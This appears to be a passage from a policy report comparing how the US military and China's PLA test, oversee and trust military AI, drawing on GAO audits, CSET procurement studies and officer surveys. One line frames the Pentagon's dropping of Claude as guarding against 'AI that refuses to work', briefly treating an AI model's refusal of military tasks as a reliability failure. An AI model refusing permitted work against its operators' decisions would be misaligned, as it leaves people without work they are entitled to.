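Jensen and Kwon attach a condition, that the algorithm must share "a common set of contextual reference points" with the soldier. A lieutenant ordered to stop the enemy from using a bridge knows from training and common sense not to blow it up while refugees are crossing. A swarm would hold back only if somebody had put that restriction into the software or the order. Jensen and Kwon want the Army to build an inventory of such references from exercises and war games. This would be a huge job, and gaps in the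 inventory might show up only in combat.

The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons somewhat resembles a mission order, since it limits when and where a weapon operates but lets the weapon find the targets. But the US military still does not authorize any offensive, fully autonomous weapons, so its habit of delegating to people has not yet led to the weapons we would expect from this argument.

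### What a machine lacks

An army's habit of trusting subordinates might not carry over to machines. According to the Army's manual, trust rests on "professional competence, character, and commitment", and soldiers build it through shared experience. A machine can at most show competence. An officer can ask a captain why she wants to move upstream, and punish her if she disobeys an order without good cause, but neither option works well with a drone.

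Disciplined initiative also requires more than reliability, because reliability applies to given conditions, while initiative matters most when conditions have changed from those anyone planned for. An extremely reliable algorithm could therefore still fail to detect that its orders no longer make sense. In *From Reliability to Fit*, Pfaff (2026) makes the related argument that the Army should look beyond a model's reliability to how well people and machines adapt together under uncertainty.

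According to C4ISRNET, Jensen asked whether algorithms were "fundamentally irreconcilable" with mission command, which he described as "a management of trust". In a later article, he and Kwon argue that the two can be reconciled, given enough education and data.

Two experiments have measured how much current or future American officers trust AI. For *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. He used a conjoint experiment, which varies several features of an imaginary system to see how each affects people's answers. The imaginary systems were for strategic-level decisions, such as whether to use force abroad.

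The officers trusted AI more when it was precise, had a non-lethal purpose and remained under some human control. They also weighed the chance of success against harm to civilians and soldiers, and trusted systems more when there was outside oversight, particularly by international bodies. These results fit the prediction that officers keep tight control over AI when lives are at stake, and contradict the idea that soldiers defer uncritically to machines.

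Lushenko defines trust as a decision to use a technology in the belief that it will perform as expected. This is a much weaker kind of trust than the one in the Army's manual, which also involves character. An officer could trust a program in Lushenko's sense and still refuse to let it decide whom to attack.

The other experiment tested behaviour. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave a target identification task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. The cadets made an identification, received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries, who were of similar age and education and had done the same task in an earlier study.

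This design can reveal two opposite mistakes. Automation bias is relying too much on the machine, for example by giving up a correct answer because an algorithm disagrees. Algorithm aversion is rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine. Kahn and her colleagues cite the USS *Vincennes*, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew overruled it under extreme stress.

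The cadets were less prone to such distortions than the public, and their trust in the algorithm matched its merits better. This is encouraging, but cadets are students who have yet to command soldiers, and they completed the survey in a median of 12 minutes, without the pressure of combat. The course director invited 529 cadets, of whom 236 volunteered, and those who finished earned a small amount of course credit. The study also can't show whether the cadets' training caused the difference.

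Kahn and colleagues also cite earlier research in which people made more automation-bias errors with software that was consistently very accurate than with software whose accuracy varied. If an army makes its targeting algorithm more reliable, its operators may therefore become less likely to catch the remaining mistakes, unless they are trained to stay alert.

Neither experiment measured the effect of mission command. To do that, researchers would need to compare officers who are used to different styles of command, ideally including some from the PLA. No one appears to have published such a comparison, so the surveys can show that American officers are cautious about AI, but not that their command style is the reason.

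### Neither army is true to type

All four arguments rest on the assumption that armies command the way their doctrine describes, which is often untrue. An American general with live drone video can watch a single platoon and tell its lieutenant where to move. Jensen and Kwon trace the revival of mission command after 2012 partly to Iraq and Afghanistan, where centralized control could not keep up with the fighting. General Stephen Townsend admitted that many soldiers found mission command "confusing or insincere", according to the American military base Joint Base Langley-Eustis. Senior leaders said mandatory training took away junior leaders' chances to lead.

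AI could make this worse. T2COM's *Mission Command*, a list of research questions and readings, describes a 2025 paper by Captain Stephanie Albanese, who warns that giving every level of command the same live information may weaken disciplined initiative. A general who sees what a captain sees may be tempted to decide for her. Matei and Reed (2025), in *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management*, propose giving each level different information. AI would condense reports going up the chain of command and turn them into short guidance going down. But a program that selects what a captain sees also limits what she can decide, even if nobody gives her an order.

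The PLA also departs from its stereotype of centralized command, because its own doctrine prescribes a form of mission command. *The Transformation of the Chinese People’s Liberation Army into a ‘World-class Military’*, a study by the German research institute SWP, finds that Xi's centralization of power and insistence on strict Party discipline work against mission command. Officers who have just seen their superiors disappear are unlikely to improvise. The China analyst Larry Wortzel told The Washington Times (2025) that giving commissars equal authority with commanders may also hinder rapid decisions with AI.

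The two armies are therefore more alike than their manuals and slogans suggest, but their systems still reward different habits. An American general who micromanages is ignoring Army doctrine, while a Chinese general who refers every decision to his superiors is probably protecting his career.

### Different reasons for the same controls

The argument that mission command makes officers cautious about machines has the best evidence, since the war college officers trusted AI more when humans kept some control. But any well-trained army might show the same result. The idea that mission command makes it easier to delegate to machines is so far mainly a proposal.

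The two arguments about Party control conflict less than they seem to, because one concerns the leadership's control over weapons and the other concerns the operators'. A leader who fears both rogue machines and disloyal officers could want weapons that obey Beijing closely and give the crew little say. This reading of the purges and the self-criticism is plausible, but there is not yet enough public evidence about Chinese weapons to confirm it.

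Different motives can still produce a demand for the same features. The reasons below are illustrative.

| Feature | Why an American commander might want it | Why the Party might want it |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable behaviour | The commander answers for whatever the weapon does | An unplanned attack is a use of force that the Party did not authorize |
| Limits on targets, time and area | They put the commander's intent into a form the weapon can follow | They keep the weapon within the authority granted before launch |
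| A record of each decision | Investigators can tell a software fault from a crew's mistake | Political officers can check who ordered what |
| A stop command | The crew can react to something headquarters hasn't seen | Leaders can halt an attack that has become politically dangerous |

The two styles of command lead to different demands for control when the crew and headquarters disagree. Suppose a drone crew aborts an attack because a ferry has come too close, but headquarters wants the attack to continue. Mission command favours leaving the decision to the crew, who can see the ferry. A Party that doubts the crew's loyalty has more reason to want a switch at headquarters that can override the crew's.

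The effect of command style depends on the weapon. In the United States, only the president can authorize the use of nuclear weapons. When a mistake could start a war, an army that normally delegates may want as much central control as one that does not.

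## Does the US military follow its own AI principles?

The US military follows its AI principles only partly. By April 2026 the Defense Department had finished a little over half of the tasks it set itself in 2022 for putting them into practice. But it has left most of the posts in its responsible-AI team empty, and it has cut the staff of the office that independently oversees weapons testing. There isn't enough public evidence to tell whether its AI weapons are unreliable.

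### How an outsider can judge

Delaying a weapon because it fails too often is better evidence that a military cares about reliability than publishing a principle. Publishing is easy, so a military will do it whether or not it means what it says. A delay leaves soldiers without the weapon, draws complaints from the contractor and has to be explained to Congress, so a military that didn't care about reliability would rarely delay a weapon for that reason.

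Delaying a faulty weapon can be much stronger evidence that a military is serious about reliability than publishing principles is. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an observer thinks a military is equally likely to be serious or indifferent. If a serious military publishes principles 95 percent of the time and an indifferent one 90 percent of the time, seeing the principles raises the chance that the military is serious from 50 to just 51 percent. If a serious military delays a faulty weapon 40 percent of the time and an indifferent one 5 percent of the time, seeing a delay raises the chance from 50 to 89 percent. Seeing no delay lowers it from 50 to 39 percent, but only if the military would have made a delay public.

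Outsiders can look for six signs of this kind.

| Sign | Why it is costly | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Money and staff for testing | They could have gone to more weapons | A large budget can pay for easy tests |
| Reliability requirements in contracts | Suppliers charge more and may fail to meet them | Vague wording lets almost any product pass |
| Reviews held | They take up senior officials' time and can end in refusal | Officials may approve everything |
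| Few waivers granted | Urgently needed weapons have to wait | Officials may classify weapons as exempt instead |
| Weapons delayed or cancelled as unreliable | The military loses time and money | Weapons are late for many other reasons |
| Incidents investigated | The findings can end careers | A military that investigates more seems to have more accidents |

For the United States, there is plenty of public evidence about staff, some about requirements and very little about reviews and waivers.

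### The October 2026 audit

The best AI-specific evidence is GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an audit published on 14 October 2026. GAO surveyed ten parts of the Department, such as armed services and defence agencies, about one AI project each. The projects included automatic target recognition and agentic AI, software that carries out several steps of a task by itself. The Department had reported 378 uses of AI as of February 2026.

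ExecutiveGov reports that most of the ten had taken at least initial steps to set up oversight and apply the six tenets that Deputy Secretary Hicks issued in 2021. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, an NPR story, is less favorable.

Four of the ten officials who answered said that the requirements for their projects weren't aligned with the tenets. The products may still be good, since a contract could demand 99 percent accuracy without anyone having thought about the tenets. But in those four projects the quality of the requirements depended on whoever wrote them, which the tenets were supposed to prevent.

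Three officials didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system once it was in use. The Department's reliability principle calls for testing throughout a system's life. If an enemy starts hanging nets over its trucks, an algorithm that used to recognize them may begin to miss them. Without monitoring, the unit using the algorithm may not find out until the trucks attack.

Six officials said their teams had identified risks in using the system in the field. Finding risks is part of a tester's job, so the four officials who didn't report any may be a greater concern, unless their projects were too new for anyone to have looked.

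GAO also checked progress on the 64 lines of effort from June 2022, and according to Military Times, 29 were still incomplete in April 2026. The count doesn't weight tasks by difficulty. Officials told GAO that one of the first tasks they completed was getting each part of the Department to designate or hire someone to lead on responsible AI, which is much easier than building a way to monitor algorithms in combat.

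The Responsible AI Division, which supports this work from the Pentagon's central AI office, was allowed ten staff but had only three by February 2026, or one for every 126 uses of AI. That ratio somewhat overstates the shortage, because the armed services and agencies are supposed to apply the tenets themselves, and the division mostly supplies guidance, tools and training. Still, the division told GAO that it was unlikely to fill the vacancies while the AI office was being reorganized. The office's chief had reported directly to the deputy secretary until August 2025, when the Department placed the office under the under secretary for research and engineering. The people responsible for AI safety are now one level further from the Department's leadership.

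Some of this started before Defense Secretary Hegseth's push for speed. The working council on responsible AI stopped meeting in late 2024, before he took office, and resumed in August 2025, while he was in charge. Officials told GAO that the division had been too busy with other work, including writing guidance on generative AI, to organize meetings. Four parts of the Department said they ran into problems during the gap that they could have handled better with help from the others.

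### What ten projects can show

Ten projects out of 378 is a very small sample. If GAO had picked them at random, finding four whose requirements weren't aligned with the tenets would mean, with 95 percent confidence, that the same was true of between 12 and 74 percent of all the Department's projects, which could be a small minority or a large majority.

Finding the problem in at least four of ten randomly sampled projects would still mean that it was probably fairly common across the Department. If only one project in ten had the problem, the chance of finding at least four in the sample would be about 1 in 80.

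But GAO did not choose the projects at random, so neither calculation strictly applies. If it favoured important or advanced projects, the rest of the Department could be doing better or worse. The officials were also describing their own work, which people tend to do generously, so their admissions are more believable than their reassurances. And an official who doesn't know about monitoring may not be in charge of it.

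The audit is therefore good evidence that projects with these gaps exist in several parts of the Department, years after the tenets came out, but it doesn't reliably indicate how many there are. It also doesn't measure how often any of the ten systems makes mistakes, so it can't show whether projects that follow the tenets produce more reliable AI than projects that don't.

### Fewer people to check the tests

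The Pentagon has an independent office, the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, that oversees how the armed services test their weapons in realistic conditions. Its independence matters because the services want their new weapons to pass, and the office's staff have less reason to overlook a bad result.

In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to cut its authorized civilian posts from 126 to 30 and end its contractor support within seven days, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*. He expected the cuts to save $300 million a year. The number of posts later rose to 45.

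GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a June audit, reports that as a result, the remaining staff had to take on more weapons, weapons they lacked the expertise to judge, or both. A stoppage on a support contract also disrupted their access to test data for about two months.

The office responded partly by overseeing fewer weapons. GAO figures show that its oversight list fell from 265 programmes in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025, after staying at 237 or above for four years. Even so, each civilian post now covers nearly four programmes, up from about two before the cuts. Some removals had other causes, since the office also drops weapons when they finish testing or when the Department cancels or merges them.

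The cuts reduced the land warfare team from 19 posts to 5, while the cyber team was restored to 9 of its original 10. Hegseth's reorganization also closed a directorate that dealt with emerging technologies, and staff told GAO that they lacked expertise in electronic warfare. That gap is especially bad for autonomous weapons, because someone must be able to tell whether a test included realistic jamming.

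GAO found that in February 2026 the test office was overseeing only 15 of about 110 efforts (14 percent) on the "middle tier of acquisition", a fast track for prototypes and new equipment that programmes are meant to complete within five years. This was although the office had received $10.6 million in fiscal year 2024 specifically to oversee more of them. Its staff worried that the services could use the fast track to avoid tests that the law requires for other weapons.

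The other 95 or so efforts aren't necessarily breaking any rule, because the fast track is currently outside the office's formal mandate, and the services may be testing them properly on their own. The figure also covers all kinds of weapons, many with little or no AI. Still, it shows that independent testers rarely examine weapons the Pentagon wants to field quickly, and Hegseth wants it to field AI quickly too.

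The cuts also affect the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. The director of the test office belongs to the working group that advises the officials who conduct the senior reviews, according to a March primer by the Congressional Research Service (2026). With fewer staff, the director will probably know less about the weapons the group considers.

Defense News points out that GAO found a risk of weapons reaching soldiers with undetected faults, but no case where this had happened. The lack of a confirmed case isn't very reassuring, because a fault that nobody looks for won't be confirmed until the weapon fails in use.

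### Is speed worth the risk?

Hegseth defended his wider reform of weapons buying in November 2025 by saying, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." He meant that the Pentagon should accept more failed projects so that soldiers aren't stuck with old equipment. He has a point, because the largest weapons programmes now take an average of more than 12 years to deliver a capability, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026). Even a well-tested drone would be of little use today if it had been designed to beat the jammers of 2014.

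The same assessment suggests that rushing often doesn't save time. Between 2018 and 2025, 18 of 40 fast-track programmes began with immature technology, meaning that engineers still had to get important parts working. Some of the programmes GAO reviewed are ending without delivering anything soldiers can use. GAO recommended that the Pentagon start with mature technology or develop the immature parts separately, and the Pentagon agreed.

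These delays are weak evidence about the Pentagon's standards, though. An outsider can't learn from a programme delayed by a faulty engine whether the Pentagon would hold back a drone that confuses buses with tanks. A useful test would be a case where such a drone was ready in every other way.

The dispute with Anthropic may be a better guide to what the Department will make sacrifices for. It made a sacrifice for reliability when it gave up Claude, a model it was using in a war, though doing so guards only against AI that refuses to work.

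### What is public about the weapons reviews

In March 2019, more than six years after the Pentagon first issued its directive on autonomous weapons, a spokesperson said no weapon had yet needed a senior review, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews*.

The Pentagon may not have built any weapon that needed a review, which would suggest caution. Or it may have built weapons that could select their own targets but classified them as semi-autonomous, which exempts them from review. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right from the statement alone. They would need to know how officials classified each weapon.

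Since then the Pentagon has revealed even less. After it reissued the directive in 2023, a senior official told DefenseScoop that the review process had started but the details were "not unclassified". A spokesperson then refused to comment on the process "with regard to any particular weapon system", and wouldn't explain why. In June 2026, DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* still described the Pentagon as "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies the directive.

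Some secrecy is reasonable. If China learned that a particular American drone had passed a review for attacking ships without supervision, its navy could prepare decoys. But the Pentagon could publish how many weapons it reviewed, approved and rejected each year without naming them. Even one rejection would be better evidence that the reviews matter than another promise to act responsibly.

Congress gets more information than the public. Until the end of 2029, the Pentagon must send the defence committees a yearly report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*. The defence act for fiscal year 2026 added a requirement that the report include information about legal reviews, according to *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, an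 entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws.

For waivers of the directive, the same act's *Notification requirements for waivers issued under Department of Defense guidance*, in the U.S. Code, gives the secretary 30 days to tell the committees the reason, the weapon and how long the waiver will last. The duration is useful because the directive sets no time limit. The notice should be unclassified, with a classified annex if necessary, but nobody has to publish it. A deputy secretary who knows that Congress will ask questions within a month may grant fewer waivers, but may also prefer to argue that a weapon never needed a review.

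The secretary must also notify the committees within 30 days of changing the directive, according to an April paper by the Congressional Research Service (2026). If the Pentagon has issued the update that President Trump wanted by early September without announcing it, some members of Congress should already know.

Information about accidents is similarly lacking. In June 2026 Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the Pentagon about its directive, asking about harm from autonomous weapons, semi-autonomous weapons and AI targeting recommendations, and about safeguards for civilians in countries that host American forces (Gallego 2026). His questions suggest that the Pentagon does not publish figures on such harm. The register of failures proposed in the stalled Senate bill would give investigators a starting point.

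### The Department's defence

The Department agreed with both recommendations in GAO's October audit, which were to give the working council a charter and to deal with the staff shortage. It hadn't carried out either by 22 October, but that was only eight days after the audit came out.

The Department's record on earlier promises is mixed. GAO once recommended that it set up a regular process for updating its AI strategy, and by March 2024 GAO was satisfied that it had. GAO also recommended that it finish defining and identifying its AI workforce. The Department partly agreed, and in August 2024 it produced a plan with a deadline of September 2026 but said the work needed more money. By September 2025 it had given GAO no further update. The Department seems to be better at writing documents than at identifying staff and filling posts, and its 64 lines of effort and seven empty posts fit that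 pattern.

Another defence is that some of the ten projects were at an early stage, as Alissa Czyz, who directed the audit, told NPR. She also pointed out that the tenets come from a memo, not a formal "department instruction". An early stage is a fair excuse for not knowing who will monitor a system in service, since that may be years away. It's a weaker excuse for missing requirements, because a project needs those at the start. A team that adds an off switch after building a drone will probably have to redesign part of it.

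The Pentagon has written firmer rules for AI that helps write software. An instruction that took effect on 8 September 2026 treats AI-written code as unverified and requires a human to approve any AI-generated change that affects safety or security, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. Teams must also record which models they used. These duties are specific enough for an auditor to check, but they do not cover the accuracy of AI that finds targets.

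Contracts could do the same for targeting software. But GAO found that the Defense Department was one of four agencies not prepared to collect lessons from buying AI, such as which contract terms on testing had worked, because its policies didn't require it. A manager who writes a good test requirement for one drone therefore has no regular way to share it with the manager of the next one.

Officials say that humans make every decision about targets. In June 2026 Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, promised to keep "human judgment at the center of every targeting decision", NDTV reports. If humans do make all these decisions, the armed forces are being more careful than the directive requires. The Pentagon deserves some credit for this, though outsiders cannot verify the claim.

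The principles also cover control, while the audits are mainly about reliability. Adm. Frank Bradley, who leads US special operations forces, said that before AI chooses targets, people must be confident it will "deliver violence only where we intend it to be delivered", according to AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026). The same confidence matters when a person makes the final choice from a list the software has drawn up.

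The strike on a school in the Iranian city of Minab may show why. It killed an estimated 120 children, and the Pentagon announced an investigation. Kevin Baker blames outdated information in Maven, though his account is unproven. If he is right, and officials are right that a human decides on every target, then someone reviewed and approved what the software proposed.

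## What is known about how the Chinese military tests and fields AI?

Outsiders know far more about the AI that the PLA wants to buy than about how well it works. They can judge the Pentagon by signs such as spending on tests, reliability requirements and delayed weapons, but the PLA discloses few of these. It has no public auditor like GAO, publishes few test results and opens some contracts only to invited bidders. The best evidence comes from the tenders and award notices that the PLA publishes for suppliers.

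### What the PLA asks for and buys

Researchers at Georgetown's CSET have studied PLA procurement records several times. *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), by Ryan Fedasiuk, Jennifer Melot and Ben Murphy, analysed 343 AI-related equipment contracts from 2020, selected from about 66,000 procurement records. Most earlier work had dealt with the PLA's ambitions because, as CSET noted, the PLA prefers to keep its actual technical capabilities secret.

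CSET compared American and Chinese purchases in the same year by sorting both militaries' contracts into seven categories, including autonomous vehicles, target recognition, and simulation and training, but had no separate category for testing. If a PLA unit paid for a drone and its trial flights under one contract, the whole sum would presumably count as spending on vehicles. The comparison therefore can't show which military spent more on testing.

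The newer studies use many more documents. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) covers who supplies the PLA with AI. It draws on 2,857 award notices from 2023 and 2024 and identifies 1,560 organizations that won at least one contract. CSET's *Wish List*, published five months later, covers what the PLA asked for in more than 9,000 tenders from the same two years.

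| Study | Documents | What they can't show |
|---|---|---|
| CSET, 2021 | 343 equipment contracts | Whether the equipment worked |
| McFaul and colleagues, 2025 | 2,857 award notices | What most of the contracts required in detail |
| CSET, 2026 | More than 9,000 tenders | Whether the PLA adopted what it asked for |

Only 2,090 of the award notices listed a price. Those contracts were worth $535.5 million in total, an average of about $256,000, while China's military spending is several hundred billion dollars a year. An average contract would pay for only two test shots of a $100,000 munition, so these contracts can't have covered much live weapons testing. Money for live testing may be in other budgets, including secret ones.

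CSET also found no tenders for major weapons systems, and its researchers left most requests for robots and autonomous vehicles for a later study. The remaining tenders are mainly for software that gathers intelligence, finds targets, advises commanders or protects networks.

The researchers also have a policy interest. In April 2026 two of them, McFaul and Bresnick, used the PLA's procurement documents in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* to argue for tighter limits on the PLA's access to American chips. This doesn't make their figures wrong, but researchers who want to know what the PLA could gain from American chips will naturally look more closely at the abilities it wants than at the tests it requires.

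### Do the tenders ask for reliable AI?

Some tenders set precise targets, but the clearest examples are for security cameras. According to CSET, the PLA asked for cameras that could identify someone from the side of the face with up to 97 percent accuracy. At that rate, a camera checking 1,000 people a day at a base gate would make about 30 mistakes a day.

The PLA also wanted an "erroneous capture rate" of less than one in 10 million. If each image counts as one trial, a supplier would need to process about 30 million images in a row without an error to show this with 95 percent confidence. Over six months, that is about two images a second, day and night. A supplier could run this test on stored images, but copying an untested figure from a brochure would be much easier, so the requirement is of little use unless the PLA checks that suppliers meet it.

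Other requests are vaguer. One was for communications with "high reliability" to support reconnaissance and fire from several kinds of forces, but CSET quotes no maximum failure rate. Another was for a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once over more than 200 miles. An operator can't watch each of 80 drones closely, so it matters whether one command can recall them all, but CSET's description doesn't mention such a command.

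The most explicit testing requirement that CSET describes is in a tender for deepfake detection software. The PLA wanted four detection models and three benchmark datasets, which are collections of examples for measuring how often a model is right. A good benchmark will show whether all four models miss the same kind of fake.

McFaul and colleagues mention two contracts for verification, which means checking that a system does what it should. Northwestern Polytechnical University won almost $700,000 in November 2023 for "the Design and Verification of a Certain Model Algorithm", so it was apparently going to check its own design. Rainbow UAV Technology, which makes the Rainbow-4 military drone, won a contract to develop ways to verify how well the drone's sensors perform.

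Developers everywhere test their own products, but a drone maker that also writes the measures of success can easily leave out conditions its product handles badly, such as fog. The PLA may repeat the tests independently, and two contracts are far too few to show its usual practice.

Nobody outside CSET can work out how common such requirements are. CSET chose not to count tenders by military task or AI technique, because some gave too little detail and others covered several tasks. The documents are no longer online, and CSET withheld references to individual tenders because they are sensitive.

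CSET describes no tender that requires explainable AI or a way for a human to override a weapon. One request does ask for pictures of network traffic to help human operators spot problems, make better decisions and control the network. But the researchers weren't looking for override requirements, and they set aside most of the tenders for autonomous vehicles, where such requirements would matter most. They could learn a lot by searching all 9,000 documents for terms such as "failure rate", "acceptance test" and "manual control".

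### Who checks that the equipment works?

Many tenders gave suppliers only three to six months to finish the work. CSET concludes from the short deadlines and small budgets that the PLA is trying out many ideas and expects little of each one. This could be a sensible way to find out what works, since the PLA could have ten companies each build a cheap program to recognize ships, test them all and keep the best. But the PLA could also put a program into service because it looked good in a demonstration, and we can't tell from the tenders which happened.

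News reports can blur this distinction. The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI* describes the PLA as "testing" AI for unmanned combat vehicles, ship tracking and finding targets. Its evidence is a large collection of procurement requests, which show that the PLA wanted these systems but not that anyone counted their errors.

None of the procurement studies set out to identify the PLA's test ranges, evaluation bodies or technical standards for AI, so the PLA may have them even though the studies don't describe them. Chinese authors complained before 2023 that they had too few agreed standards, but the PLA may have written more since. Outsiders can't judge the PLA's waivers because they don't know which rules officials were waiving.

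The Pentagon's annual report to Congress gives a broader picture, but the Pentagon has an interest in presenting the PLA as a threat, which helps justify its budget. The White House, however, currently wants better relations with Beijing. Both pressures show in the latest edition, the Department of War's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025). Its preface credits President Trump with the strongest relations "in many years", while its summary warns that China's build-up has made the American homeland more vulnerable. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) noted that recent editions had put more emphasis on the challenge from China.

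According to the Department of War, the PLA relies heavily on simulations and wargames to test its plans, and is "almost certainly" working to improve them with AI. It also has "blue forces" that copy the equipment, organization and tactics of the US military so that other units can train against them. Such forces could be useful for testing AI against an enemy who adapts, which the Pentagon's directive requires. The Pentagon says the PLA uses blue forces to test units and ideas, but doesn't mention trials of autonomous weapons.

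Simulations matter more to the PLA than to American forces because the PLA has never used its current equipment in a war, and Chinese leaders know this. American forces have more combat experience, but little of it is against an enemy as well equipped as China.

### What has the PLA put into service?

The PLA displayed unmanned ground vehicles, underwater drones and autonomous combat aircraft at a parade in Beijing in September 2025. The parade showed that the vehicles existed, but not whether they could navigate a muddy field on their own or distinguish a tank from a tractor, because a parade route doesn't test either ability.

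There is better evidence that the PLA uses AI to watch the sea and sky. The Department of War reports that the PLA is "investing in and fielding" new satellite technology, including automated detection and tracking from low orbits. The department gives no error rate. If the software mistakes a container ship for an aircraft carrier, the consequences depend on whether a person or another sensor checks the sighting before anyone fires a missile.

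CSET's *Machines in the Alleyways*, a notice about an article in The Diplomat, describes PLA-linked research on lethal drone swarms that could fight in cities with minimal human oversight, possibly in a war over Taiwan. The research may indicate what the PLA will field later, but the PLA could still require far more oversight before accepting such a weapon. Cities would also be among the hardest places to use a swarm reliably, because tall buildings would block its signals and civilians would be nearby.

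Cheap robots may also make the PLA more willing to accept failures. *China's War Wolves* (2026), a study of Chinese ground robots by the American think tank FDD, argues that an army willing to lose machines can keep advancing under fire and tolerate more uncertainty than one that would lose soldiers. FDD wants Washington to hold back China's robotics programmes, so it has a reason to stress the danger, but the argument is plausible.

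Sending extra robots makes up for some failures much better than others. If one robot in five breaks down, a commander who needs eight can send ten. But if the robots mistake medics for riflemen, sending more gives them more chances to make that mistake. A military could therefore be right to accept robots that often get stuck but wrong to accept ones that often misidentify people.

### DeepSeek in uniform

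The PLA also wants commercial language models. The Pentagon found in its latest report that China had been catching up with the United States in generative AI, according to DefenseScoop's *New Pentagon report on China’s military notes Beijing’s progress on LLMs* (2025). CSET found PLA requests for models made by the Chinese company DeepSeek. In other tenders, the PLA sought language models to look for early signs of an epidemic or gather information about people it might want to influence.

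A more ambitious tender called for several large models to work together on video, speech, text and computer code from news and government sources. An officer who saw only the final result would struggle to find an error made at an early step, such as a mistranslated speech. The linked systems of NATO's members present the same problem.

For an article on the PLA's use of DeepSeek, carried by Taipei Times (2025), Reuters reviewed procurement notices and patents and found that PLA affiliates wanted and used chips made by the Chinese company Huawei. Reuters couldn't verify all the tenders behind a Jamestown Foundation study of DeepSeek's military use. The Chinese defence ministry, DeepSeek and the state arms maker Norinco did not answer its questions about military AI.

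CSET's descriptions of the language-model tenders don't mention limits on what a model may do, checks for invented facts, or a requirement that an officer confirm the model's answers. The full tenders may include these safeguards, and a unit could also add them after delivery.

DeepSeek releases its models for anyone to download, so the PLA can run them on its own computers. This gives the PLA more control over its supply than the Pentagon had with Claude, because DeepSeek can't switch off a copy that the PLA already has. But DeepSeek also can't see how that copy is performing or correct it remotely. If the company found that one of its models tended to describe military units that don't exist, the PLA would have to learn of the problem and install the correction itself.

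### Corruption and the campaign against it

Corruption is a good reason to doubt that the PLA follows whatever testing standards it has on paper, because a supplier could bribe an inspector to pass a weapon that doesn't work. The most prominent case is Li Shangfu, who lost his post as defence minister in October 2023. According to the Department of War, the reason was probably corruption in weapons procurement when he ran the Central Military Commission's Equipment Development Department. His case concerns weapons in general and doesn't show that any particular AI system is faulty.

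AI contracts may be harder to police than contracts for warships because they are small and numerous, and many go to companies new to military work. Of the 338 organizations that won at least two of the contracts studied by McFaul and colleagues, 243 were companies that declared no state ownership, and most such companies were founded after 2010. An inspector can count the missile tubes on a ship, but needs specialist knowledge to tell whether a target-recognition program has memorized its test images.

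The campaign against corruption suggests that Chinese leaders want equipment that works. In July 2024 the Party promised to strengthen its discipline inspectors and investigate more cases of collusion between the public and private sectors. Later military rules against "fabricated training results" suggest the same.

But Xi could also use corruption charges to remove officers he doesn't trust, and both motives may be present in the same case. Punishing officials for buying a faulty radar also doesn't fix it. Reopening old test results and taking faulty equipment out of service would be much better evidence of a concern for reliability, though investigators may be doing this in secret.

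The effect on testers is uncertain too. An engineer who has seen colleagues go to prison may refuse to approve a drone that may be unreliable. But if the drone's maker has powerful friends, the same engineer may approve it quickly for fear of being punished for opposing them.

### Why fewer known failures prove little

Some Chinese military failures become public only because Americans reveal them. In *Department of War Just Released 2025 China Military Power Report*, the China analyst Erickson (2025) lists the sinking of a Chinese navy vessel at its pier and previously unreported removals of senior officers among the Pentagon's disclosures. Failures of AI are among the least likely to come out, because a satellite can photograph a sunken ship but not an algorithm that confuses fishing boats with patrol vessels.

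Hearing of no delayed weapons is therefore weak evidence that the PLA is not serious about reliability. The earlier Pentagon example used invented numbers and assumed that every delay became public. In that example, hearing of no delay lowered the chance that a military was serious about reliability from 50 to 39 percent. If only one delay in 20 became public, the chance would fall only to 49.6 percent.

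Secrecy can also make the military with more AI failures appear to have fewer. Suppose the United States had 20 serious AI failures and 10 became public, while China had 40 and 4 did. Outsiders would know of more American failures, although China had twice as many.

Thanks to GAO, outsiders can be highly confident that the Pentagon has left responsible-AI posts empty and cut its testing staff. They can be fairly confident that the PLA is buying a wide range of AI quickly and in small amounts, but they can't tell whether the PLA has more or fewer testers than the Pentagon or is stricter with suppliers.

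The gap in openness between the US and China is smaller for the weapons themselves, because the Pentagon doesn't publish error rates for its weapons either. Even if China published all its test results, outsiders would have no American figures to compare them with.

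## When does wanting reliable weapons give rivals a shared interest?

Two rivals share an interest in reliable weapons when each would lose more from the escalation after the other's accident than it would gain if the other's weapon failed. Even then, an agreement helps only if neither state would find it worthwhile to take precautions alone, but both would be better off if both took them.

### Wanting the same thing separately

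Rivals have a shared interest in reliable weapons when each wants the other's weapons to be reliable too. If both send armed uncrewed boats into the same strait, for example, neither wants the other's boats to open fire by mistake. If each state only wants its own weapons to be reliable, their interests are parallel rather than shared. Two rival navies may both want their own torpedoes to run straight, but each would be glad if the other's went off course.

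Rivals with a parallel interest in reliable weapons need no agreement, because each can fix its own. *AI and International Stability* (2021), a study by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, points out that militaries naturally want equipment that works. But they arguably put safety second when they weigh the risk of accidents against the risk of falling behind. Scharre led the group that drafted the Pentagon's original directive on autonomous weapons.

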